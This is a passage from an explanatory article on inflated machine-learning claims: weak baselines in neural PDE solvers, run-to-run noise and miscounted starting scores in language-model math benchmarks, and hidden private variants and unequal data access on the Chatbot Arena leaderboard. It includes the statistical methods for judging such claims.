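| 2D Poisson | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The network lost in seven of the ten cases. In the first Poisson case, the published baseline took almost 20 seconds on a problem that a standard direct method solved in 12 milliseconds. The baseline used an iterative method that is excellent for very large problems but slow for small ones. Choosing that method looks more like a lack of expertise than an attempt to mislead.

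McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose the ten articles from highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where conventional methods are very good, so the sample was not random. The results are strong evidence against the claims in those articles, but little evidence about machine learning for complicated three-dimensional flows in industry.

Members of the team behind the 80-fold claim had themselves tested it against a stronger solver. Their published article is one of the four in the review in which the network performed worse than the solver.

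In other parts of machine learning, the baseline is often another trained model, and it can be weak because researchers tune their own method for longer. In an earlier example from metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, Musgrave and co-authors gave old and new methods the same network and tuned them the same way. The improvements over time were then marginal at best, according to Yang and Wang (2026) in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*. Incorrectly measured baselines have since appeared in papers on language models too.

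### Looking for results that nobody reported

Correcting the baselines does not reveal which comparisons authors left out. McGreivy and Hakim found that some of the articles they reviewed gave running times for some equations but not others, and that some abstracts mentioned only the equation with the best result. Three articles compared the network with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text or appendix.

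To measure selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim examined a second group of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained to satisfy the equation directly. PINNs are much slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. In all 60 papers, the researchers had run a standard solver to check accuracy, so they must have noticed how long it took. Only five papers (8%) gave the relative speed in the abstract, and only seven gave it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 (80%) gave the relative speed in the abstract.

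Comparing the 80% with the 8% is somewhat unfair, because only articles that compared speed could be in the first group. PINN authors may also have seen no point in reporting what their readers already knew. Still, 53 of the 60 papers left out a comparison that anyone choosing a method would want, and their authors probably had most of the information needed to make it.

Unpublished failures are harder to count. McGreivy's essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025) describes his attempt to use PINNs as a doctoral student in 2019. After much tuning, they worked on one simple equation from plasma physics, but they failed on a slightly harder one. A friend at another university had also failed. McGreivy presented the failure only on a poster at an obscure conference, and writes that four years passed before anyone published a paper on how PINNs fail. One person's experience can't show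 how common unpublished failures are, and McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

### A test for selective reporting of costs

A much broader study, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), collected comparisons of analytical methods from 27 scientific disciplines. In 1,122 of these comparisons, a neural network replaced a conventional statistical method or a simulation. To check for one kind of selective reporting, the researchers tested whether authors were more likely to give a figure for how much computing was required when the network performed better. They found no association (p = 0.81).

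With so many comparisons, the test can rule out a difference of more than about seven percentage points in how often authors gave the cost. The real margin is wider because that figure assumes the comparisons are independent, and they are not, since the full collection of 2,507 came from only 268 papers.

The more serious limitation is that "performance" here means prediction quality, such as accuracy. An author who wanted to hide how much computation a network required would do so when the amount was high, however accurate the network was. As a rough check, the study's tables show that authors gave a figure for the computation required in 196 of the 393 comparisons (50%) where the network needed no more than the method it replaced, but in 239 of the 729 (33%) where it needed more.

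Part of that gap comes from the type of baseline. Authors who compare a network with a simulation give numbers more often, and the network usually needs less compute in those comparisons. This alone would produce rates of about 43% and 37%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The gap means that the reported numbers come disproportionately from cases where the network needed little compute. It need not mean that anyone concealed how much compute a network needed, since an author whose network is faster has an obvious reason to measure by how much.

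The test also can't detect unpublished comparisons, or those in papers that didn't report computation, which Manso and colleagues excluded. Nor did they check whether the baselines were strong. They estimate that networks replacing a simulation needed about 600 times less computation on average, but that figure includes any unfair comparisons in the original papers. Some unfavourable results do get published. In 19% of the 1,122 comparisons they collected, the network needed more computation and performed no better.

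### Replies and later comparisons

In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepted that fair comparison was a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems. Brandstetter had co-written one of the ten articles that McGreivy and Hakim re-ran, and its authors posted a new version after hearing from them. According to McGreivy's essay, Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, expects better results on complex industrial problems. This is plausible because conventional solvers are slow on such problems, but the ten re-runs neither support nor contradict it.

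Some later researchers have adopted the equal-accuracy rule. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) describes coarsening the solver's grid until the solver was only as accurate as the network. The network was then about twice as fast on the heat equation and four times as fast on advection. *FD-Bench* (2025) reports speed-ups of 10 to 48 times on Burgers' equation, even against solvers on coarse grids, and attributes them to the network's longer time steps. This explanation is reasonable, but a comparison with a coarse-grid solver satisfies the rule only if the solver's error is as large as the network's.

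Yang and Wang found the same problem outside fluids, in software that decides where to place material to make a structure as stiff as possible. The published times for one network implied it was 134 times faster than conventional software.

1. When Yang and Wang ran both programs on the same computer, the speed-up was 79.
2. When they replaced the conventional program with an efficient version of the same algorithm, it fell to 19.
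3. When they stopped that version as soon as its design was as stiff as the network's, it fell to 3.5.

They disclose that they chose the stopping point in the last step after seeing the runs, which gives the conventional program its best case. A second network was slower than the conventional program on all six two-dimensional problems at equal stiffness. They also tested six other methods. Two kept their advantage, one kept part of it, one lost it, and two could not be compared properly.

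Huang and colleagues measured how many predictions a network must make before it saves time. They trained Fourier neural operators to predict flow through porous material and compared them with an efficient solver that was at least as accurate. No network with an error below 1% made up the time spent preparing it in fewer than about 31,000 predictions, even though the networks ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a single CPU core. Finer grids increased the network's disadvantage because they slowed it without making it much more accurate, while the solver could match its accuracy on a coarse grid. The network's accuracy depended mainly on the amount of training data. A network is easier to justify when those data already exist or many projects can share them.

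## Reported gains in language-model reasoning that lie within the noise

A language model's score usually varies between runs of the same test because the model picks its words partly at random. In 2025 many papers reported that extra training had made small language models better at mathematics. Some of the tests had so few questions that chance could explain the gains. Other papers overstated the gains because the researchers had measured the original model's score too low.

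Most of the papers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Others used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a larger model. Researchers then compared the trained model with the original. Popular tests were AIME 2024 (30 questions from an American school competition), AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH-500 (500 questions).

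### How precise a test score is

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of correctly answering a question drawn at random from a large pool. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The variance of one result is its average squared distance from *p*:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The average of *n* independent results has a variance *n* times smaller, so the standard error of the test score is

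SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model scores 30% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The 95% interval is roughly 30% ± 16 points, or 14% to 46%. With 500 questions, the interval shrinks to ± 4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score because the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. This approximation can be poor when a test has few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. On tests with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

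The formula fails most obviously when a model gets every question wrong, because the standard error is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is now the observed score and *z* is 1.96.

| Correct answers out of 30 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
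|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 2 | −2% to 16% | 2% to 21% |
| 9 | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% |

The choice of confidence interval makes little difference at a score of 30%, but a large one on a hard new test where most models score close to zero.

### Twenty runs of the same model

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two short tests, AIME and AMC.

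The upper figure, 15 points, is almost certainly too large to be a standard deviation and is more plausibly the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs. If a model's answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score on a 30-question test can't exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. In the paper's main results table, the standard deviations on the short tests are mostly between 3 and 7 points, and none is above 9.

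With a standard deviation of 5 points, reporting the best of ten runs would raise the score by 7 or 8 points on average.

Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters moved it by up to 8 points on AIME 2024, although chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points if each figure was an average of ten runs. The original papers used between one and 64 runs, and cut answers off at between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens (pieces of words). Comparing scores across these papers is therefore risky.

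### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one standardised procedure, with ten runs on the short tests and three on the longer ones. The table shows, in percentage points, how far some of them scored above or below their starting models.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
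| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

All of these except OpenThinker used reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from the worked solutions of a much larger model, and reinforcement learning then added little. The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They considered the gains robust for only one of the nine models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR.

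They were somewhat too harsh on the others. One of their charts compares each model's average score with the spread of single runs of R1-Distill-1.5B, and they conclude that the gains fall entirely within that spread. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. The standard deviation for R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 was 4.8 points, so the standard error of its ten-run average was 1.5 points. Counting only the randomness in the answers, DeepScaleR's gain is 3.2 standard errors from zero and FastCuRL's is 3.7. STILL-3's is 2.6, which would be significant on its own but not after a Bonferroni correction for nine models.

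Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not learned from such solutions. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, far more than chance could explain. However, Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues took as a sign that researchers had fitted their methods to the 2024 questions.

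OpenThinker, the supervised model, gained about as much on the 2025 questions as on the 2024 ones. Supervised fine-tuning generally did well in the study, but it had the advantage of training on solutions from larger models. However, OpenThinker's successor scored worse on tests that its developers had left out of their announcement, falling from 55.6% to 46.9% on OlympiadBench.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

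People often judge whether two models differ by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If both models answered the same questions, this is the same mistake as analysing two measurements of one programmer as if they came from different people.

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 260 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 160 |

Model A scores 62% and model B 58%, with overlapping confidence intervals of about 58% to 66% and 54% to 62%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.17² + 2.21²) = 3.1 points, so the 4-point difference would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

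A paired analysis uses the difference between models A and B on each question, which is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The models differ on 80 of the 500 questions and A leads by 4 points, so the differences have a variance of 80/500 − 0.04² = 0.158, and their average has a standard error of √(0.158/500), or 1.8 points. A's lead is therefore 2.2 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. Pairing removes the noise caused by varying difficulty among the 420 questions on which the models agree.

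Miller gives the general formula:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. The stronger the correlation, the more precise the comparison. Researchers can only calculate it if they have the results for each question, which papers often leave out.

Some benchmarks also contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Treating the questions as independent makes the score look more precise than it is. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between questions in the same group. For an Anthropic model on DROP, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it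 rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Researchers can also calculate how many questions they need before they run or build a test:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, *ω*² is the variance across questions in one model's lead over the other, and *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the variances from randomness in each model's answers. The constants give a power of 0.80 at the usual significance threshold. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

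The example contains an arithmetic slip. With a correlation of 0.5, *ω*² should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which reduces the required number of questions to 727. But the example also assumes no randomness in the answers. With one random answer per question and the variance of 1/6 that Miller uses elsewhere, the test would need about 3,600 questions. A test with 30 questions is therefore far too small to detect a 3-point gain reliably.

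### Questions, answers and training runs

A model's score varies across sets of questions, which differ in difficulty, across repeated attempts at the same questions, and across training runs.

R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, so the formula for *n* = 30 gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for one run. The standard deviation between runs on the same questions was 4.8 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves a standard error of √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, from the choice of questions.

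Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on short tests. For this model, ten runs reduce the error from random variation in its answers to 1.5 points but leave the 6.7 points from the questions, so the total falls only from 8.3 to 6.9. The error from the questions matters if researchers are claiming better mathematical reasoning in general, but not if they only want to know how well the model does on those 30 questions. When they compare two models, pairing the results by question reduces this error.

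Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose the most likely word every time, which largely removes the random variation between answers. Miller advises against this unless researchers want to study the model at that temperature. The model may now always answer correctly a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. The uncertainty then comes from the choice of questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

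None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested finished models without retraining them, so even DeepScaleR's gains have been shown for only one trained model.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained the same model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The models answered at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the differences. The lowest-scoring model omitted the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the gap may reflect poor formatting rather than poor reasoning.

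They put the uncertainty from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and described the variation from training as roughly twice as large. Measured the same way, as standard deviations, the variation was 4.4 points between training runs and about 1.7 points for the choice of questions, a ratio of 2.5. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the training figure is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or much higher than 2.5. It may also differ for other models and training methods.

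Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, who train neural networks by trial and error to play games or control simulated robots, met this problem earlier. In 2018 Henderson and co-authors ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results looked as if they came from different algorithms. In 2021 Agarwal and co-authors showed that studies of Atari games often used too few runs to support their rankings, and recommended that researchers report intervals. Pairing helps in this field too. Lecture slides by Wu (2024) show a simple control task where the paired differences between two methods are much clearer than their separate intervals.

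### Whether repeated training costs too much

Training a large model many times can be very expensive. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 training runs per method to detect their largest difference, 6.3 points, with a power of 0.90. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs per method, and they could not afford even 11.

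The objection is sound for small differences between models that are expensive to train. But testing a finished model repeatedly costs far less than training another, so the objection doesn't justify skipping repeated tests. It also doesn't rule out repeating the training a few times when the expected gain is large. With three training runs per method and the same standard deviation, a difference of about 10 points would be significant.

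Not repeating a run can also waste researchers' time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks building five more sets of training data to fix what they took to be a problem with the first. When they later varied the seed, they withdrew five conclusions because the differences behind them were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between runs that differed only in their seed.

Researchers can also pool runs they already have, which can give much stronger evidence than comparing two single runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained 15 models with various data and settings. They compared the models with and without a second phase of training and found a difference of 6.9 points (p = 0.0008).

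Noise can also make findings of no effect unreliable. Researchers in one study concluded that careful selection of training data "does nothing", because a model trained on selected examples scored 69.5% and one trained on random examples scored 69.0%. But each score came from one run, and with a standard deviation of 4.4 points per score, the 95% interval for the difference is about ± 12 points, so selection might help or hurt considerably. Researchers who can do only one run can still report how good the resulting model is, but they have little evidence that their method caused a small improvement.

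### Starting scores that were too low

More runs don't help if researchers test the starting model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with those from Qwen's developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model.

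They listed several likely causes:

- The prompt used the wrong format, or the scoring program failed to find the answer in the model's text.
- The researchers did not use the recommended temperature.
- They cut answers off at a different length.
- They gave no worked examples in the prompt, although such examples help an untrained model follow the required format.

*Spurious Rewards*, the best-known of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The paper put the model's starting score at 49.4%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured it at 64.3%. If the higher figure is right, random rewards added only about 6.5 points. Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, mentions the discrepancy but notes that correcting it does not remove all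 of the gain.

That subtraction compares scores from two different procedures. When Chandak and colleagues posted a version of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that a better procedure might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points as well. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting both models would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew the trained models had not been released. They also accepted the reader's conclusion that the papers provided too little evidence to be confident in their claims, which is fairer than concluding that the gains were unreal.

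The Spurious Rewards team replied with more experiments in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. The 49.4% score came from Qwen's default prompt, and the prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues gave 61.6%. Latin placeholder text gave 68.8%, the highest score. The team maintained that its main results held across several prompts. But if irrelevant text can raise a score by 19.4 points without training, a similar gain after training is poor evidence that the model has learned to reason better.

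It is still unclear why random rewards help at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations. The training algorithm may reinforce habits that already work, such as writing out code, the model may be strong enough to benefit from noisy training, or it may have seen the test before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that if mathematical skill were the explanation, random rewards should also help on questions the model could not have seen. On a test made of such questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

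In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the starting and trained models the same way, as the LessWrong reader had asked. Many scoring programs look for the answer inside a box, a formatting command that mathematicians use to frame a result. A starting model might get no credit for writing "The correct answer is B", while the trained model gets credit for putting the same B in a box. Lyu scored four pairs of models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, first with programs from public code and then with one that also reads answers in ordinary text. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from the format. The figure was 77% when other language models read the answers instead.

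Lyu applied some of the public programs to tests they were not written for, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results. In one larger pair of models, almost none of the gain came from the format. Format also contributed almost nothing to the smaller models' gains on MATH-500 and another mathematics test when the scoring program read only boxed answers, because the starting models already boxed nearly all of their answers. A scoring program that misses unboxed answers therefore may not explain every low starting score in mathematics. Readers need only the saved answers of both models to check, and Chandak and colleagues have urged authors to publish these.

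## Leaderboards and unreported model variants

A leaderboard tests many models under one procedure, which removes the differences in prompts and scoring programs that make separate papers hard to compare. But a company can still test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In 2025, researchers reported that a few large companies were testing many unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena, which had become the most influential ranking of chatbots.

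### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in May 2023 as a university project. Its operators later took the name LMArena, and the site is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes how the platform ranks models by the votes of ordinary visitors. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

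A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength *β* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e^(*β*_j − *β*_i))

Operators of vote-based leaderboards find the model strengths that best fit all the votes and rescale them to resemble chess ratings, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On this scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. This inference works only if the votes are a fair sample and the models face similar prompts.

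Each score has a confidence interval. Arena also publishes a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own.

### The 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million battles and a series of leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that their concerns arose from submitting those models.

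The operators leave unreleased models out of the data they publish. To find these models, the researchers ran a program that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model to identify itself. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They could not trace 14 private models to any company.

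A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, so the counts are approximate. But the operators did not dispute the figure of 27 in their published reply. The three months came just before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta's share of private testing was probably higher than usual.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Because Llama 4 was a family of models, the 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same leaderboard entry.

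Llama 4 caused a separate controversy in April 2025. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the Llama 4 model Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users who had found it worse than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles and added the released version to the site. Listing a customized version is a different fault from picking a lucky score, because even an accurate score for that version would have misled people about the model they could use.

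### How much extra attempts help

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes the best score. In the main text of their revised paper, the gain is about 50 points from 20 variants, but in a summary box it is about 100 points from 10. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants never lowers the expected gain. The larger figure is probably left over from the first version.

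LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation had nothing to do with its site. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen. The objection is sound because the gain depends on that spread. The best of 20 draws averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 27 points produces a gain of about 50 points, and one of 53 produces a gain of about 100. For the revised version, Singh and colleagues simulated battles and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them, but such a simulation still requires an assumption about how much the variants differ.

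The operators ran their own simulation of identical variants and found that choosing the best of 50, each tested with 3,000 votes, gained about 11 points. This is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, which makes the same case as the reply, adds that the gain shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the chosen model.

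The operators measured only the effect of luck, while Singh and colleagues also included real differences between variants. LMArena defends private testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a fair defence, but a company that may enter 27 candidates still has an advantage over one that enters a single model. The winning variant is also only the one that Arena's visitors liked best. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but did worse in his own use.

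Singh and colleagues also tested the site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The operators replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, as here, the higher of two scores is on average about 6 points too high. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it may reflect a real difference in what visitors prefer.

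### Unequal access to data

Companies can also use the battles to improve their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to it. Developers whose models run elsewhere could ask the operators for at most 20% of the data from their models' battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles. The highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

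The operators objected that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covered only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama. In the revised paper, the two groups add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains about the total. The operators defend the unequal rates by arguing that showing the best models more often gives visitors a better experience.

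Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helped by training three copies of a small model on different amounts of it. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using another language model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
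| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, far more than chance could explain with 500 prompts. The operators replied that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. They are right about the size of the gain, but the data very likely helps there at least a little, because rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on the site and some prompts recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the previous month's prompts appeared again word for word.

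The leaderboard's operators had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though they listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. Many were old, but removing a model can distort the ranking if the prompts later change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired early keeps a score that is weak evidence of how it would handle the newer prompts.

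### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy. The operators, then called LMSYS, pointed out that on March 1, 2024, they had published rules for testing unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). Willison (2024) quoted the rule allowing anonymous tests on his blog on April 30, so this testing was publicly known. However, the operators also promised to state explicitly that every company could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. They said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, but Singh and colleagues found no private models from universities.

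The operators have since made several changes:

- In 2025 they amended LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* to allow multiple variants explicitly. They also promised a public list of retired models from June 15 and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1.
- On July 23, 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often.
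- On September 18, 2025, they introduced a "preliminary" label for models tested anonymously before release. It stays until a model has received enough new votes.

The preliminary label warns readers that a score may be inflated but does not correct the score. If the operators pool old and new votes, a score that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 5.5 points too high after another 3,000. Dropping the votes used to choose the variant would remove this bias immediately.

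Singh and colleagues asked for a limit on private variants and publication of every variant's score. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, include neither. Companies may test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. Arena also promises only a portion of the data, not all the leaderboard votes. A later, undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms. Readers therefore still can't tell whether a company tested one variant or 27 to get a score.

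### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

An ordinary correction for multiple comparisons is impossible if the number of attempts is unknown. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many variants could have been hidden without invalidating a published lead. They consider leaderboards on which every model answers the same fixed questions.

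The answer depends on how similar the variants are. If a company tests 27 identical models on the same questions and their answers involve no randomness, all 27 get the same score and there is nothing to choose between. Variants of one model usually fall between this extreme and complete independence. Yang and Chen describe a variant's score, measured in standard errors, as

score = true ability + √*ρ*_b × *Z* + √(*ρ*_w − *ρ*_b) × *F* + √(1 − *ρ*_w) × *ε*

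Here *Z* is luck shared by all models, such as an unusually easy set of questions. *F* is luck shared by the company's variants, and *ε* is each variant's own luck. The correlation between two variants' scores is *ρ*_w, and the correlation between a variant's score and a competitor's is *ρ*_b.

Picking the highest score inflates the result only through *ε*, because the variants share the rest of their random error. The best of 27 independent scores is on average about 2.0 standard errors too high. With a correlation of 0.56 between scores, the excess shrinks to 2.0 × √0.44, or about 1.3 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.6.

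To test a published lead, Yang and Chen proceed roughly as follows:

1. Assume that the company tested *k* variants, all exactly as good as the competitor. This is the case in which selection is most likely to create a false lead.
2. Assume a minimum correlation between any two of the variants.
3. Calculate how often the best variant would lead by at least the published margin.
4. If this happens no more than 5% of the time, the lead survives *k* variants. Find the largest *k* for which it does.
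5. Repeat this for other correlations and plot the results as a sensitivity curve.

The next table gives the required lead, in standard errors of the difference. The values are calculated from their formula, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the competitor.

| Variants tested | Independent variants | Correlation of 0.56 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
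| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 27 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

On the sensitivity curve, a lead of about 2.6 standard errors therefore holds for up to 17 variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. It would hold for only about ten independent variants. The 17 is not an estimate of how many variants the company tested.

The condition applies to every pair because a high average correlation can hide an exception. If a company tests many near-copies and one very different model, the average may be high, but the different model still gives the company another chance of a lucky score.

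### Which correlation to use

Outsiders can't measure the correlation between variants they have never seen, and measuring it is difficult even for public models. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). When they pooled all the questions, the correlation was about 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying averages its benchmark scores with equal weight, and for that kind of average the correlation was only 0.46.

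The difference arises because shorter tests give noisier scores. GSM8K contained less than a tenth of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU.

Even the 0.46 correlation depends on treating individual questions as the random sample. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample instead, the correlation rose to 0.92. The estimate varied this much for models the researchers had trained themselves, so a single correlation for a company's private variants deserves little trust.

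### Most neighbouring models are tied

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

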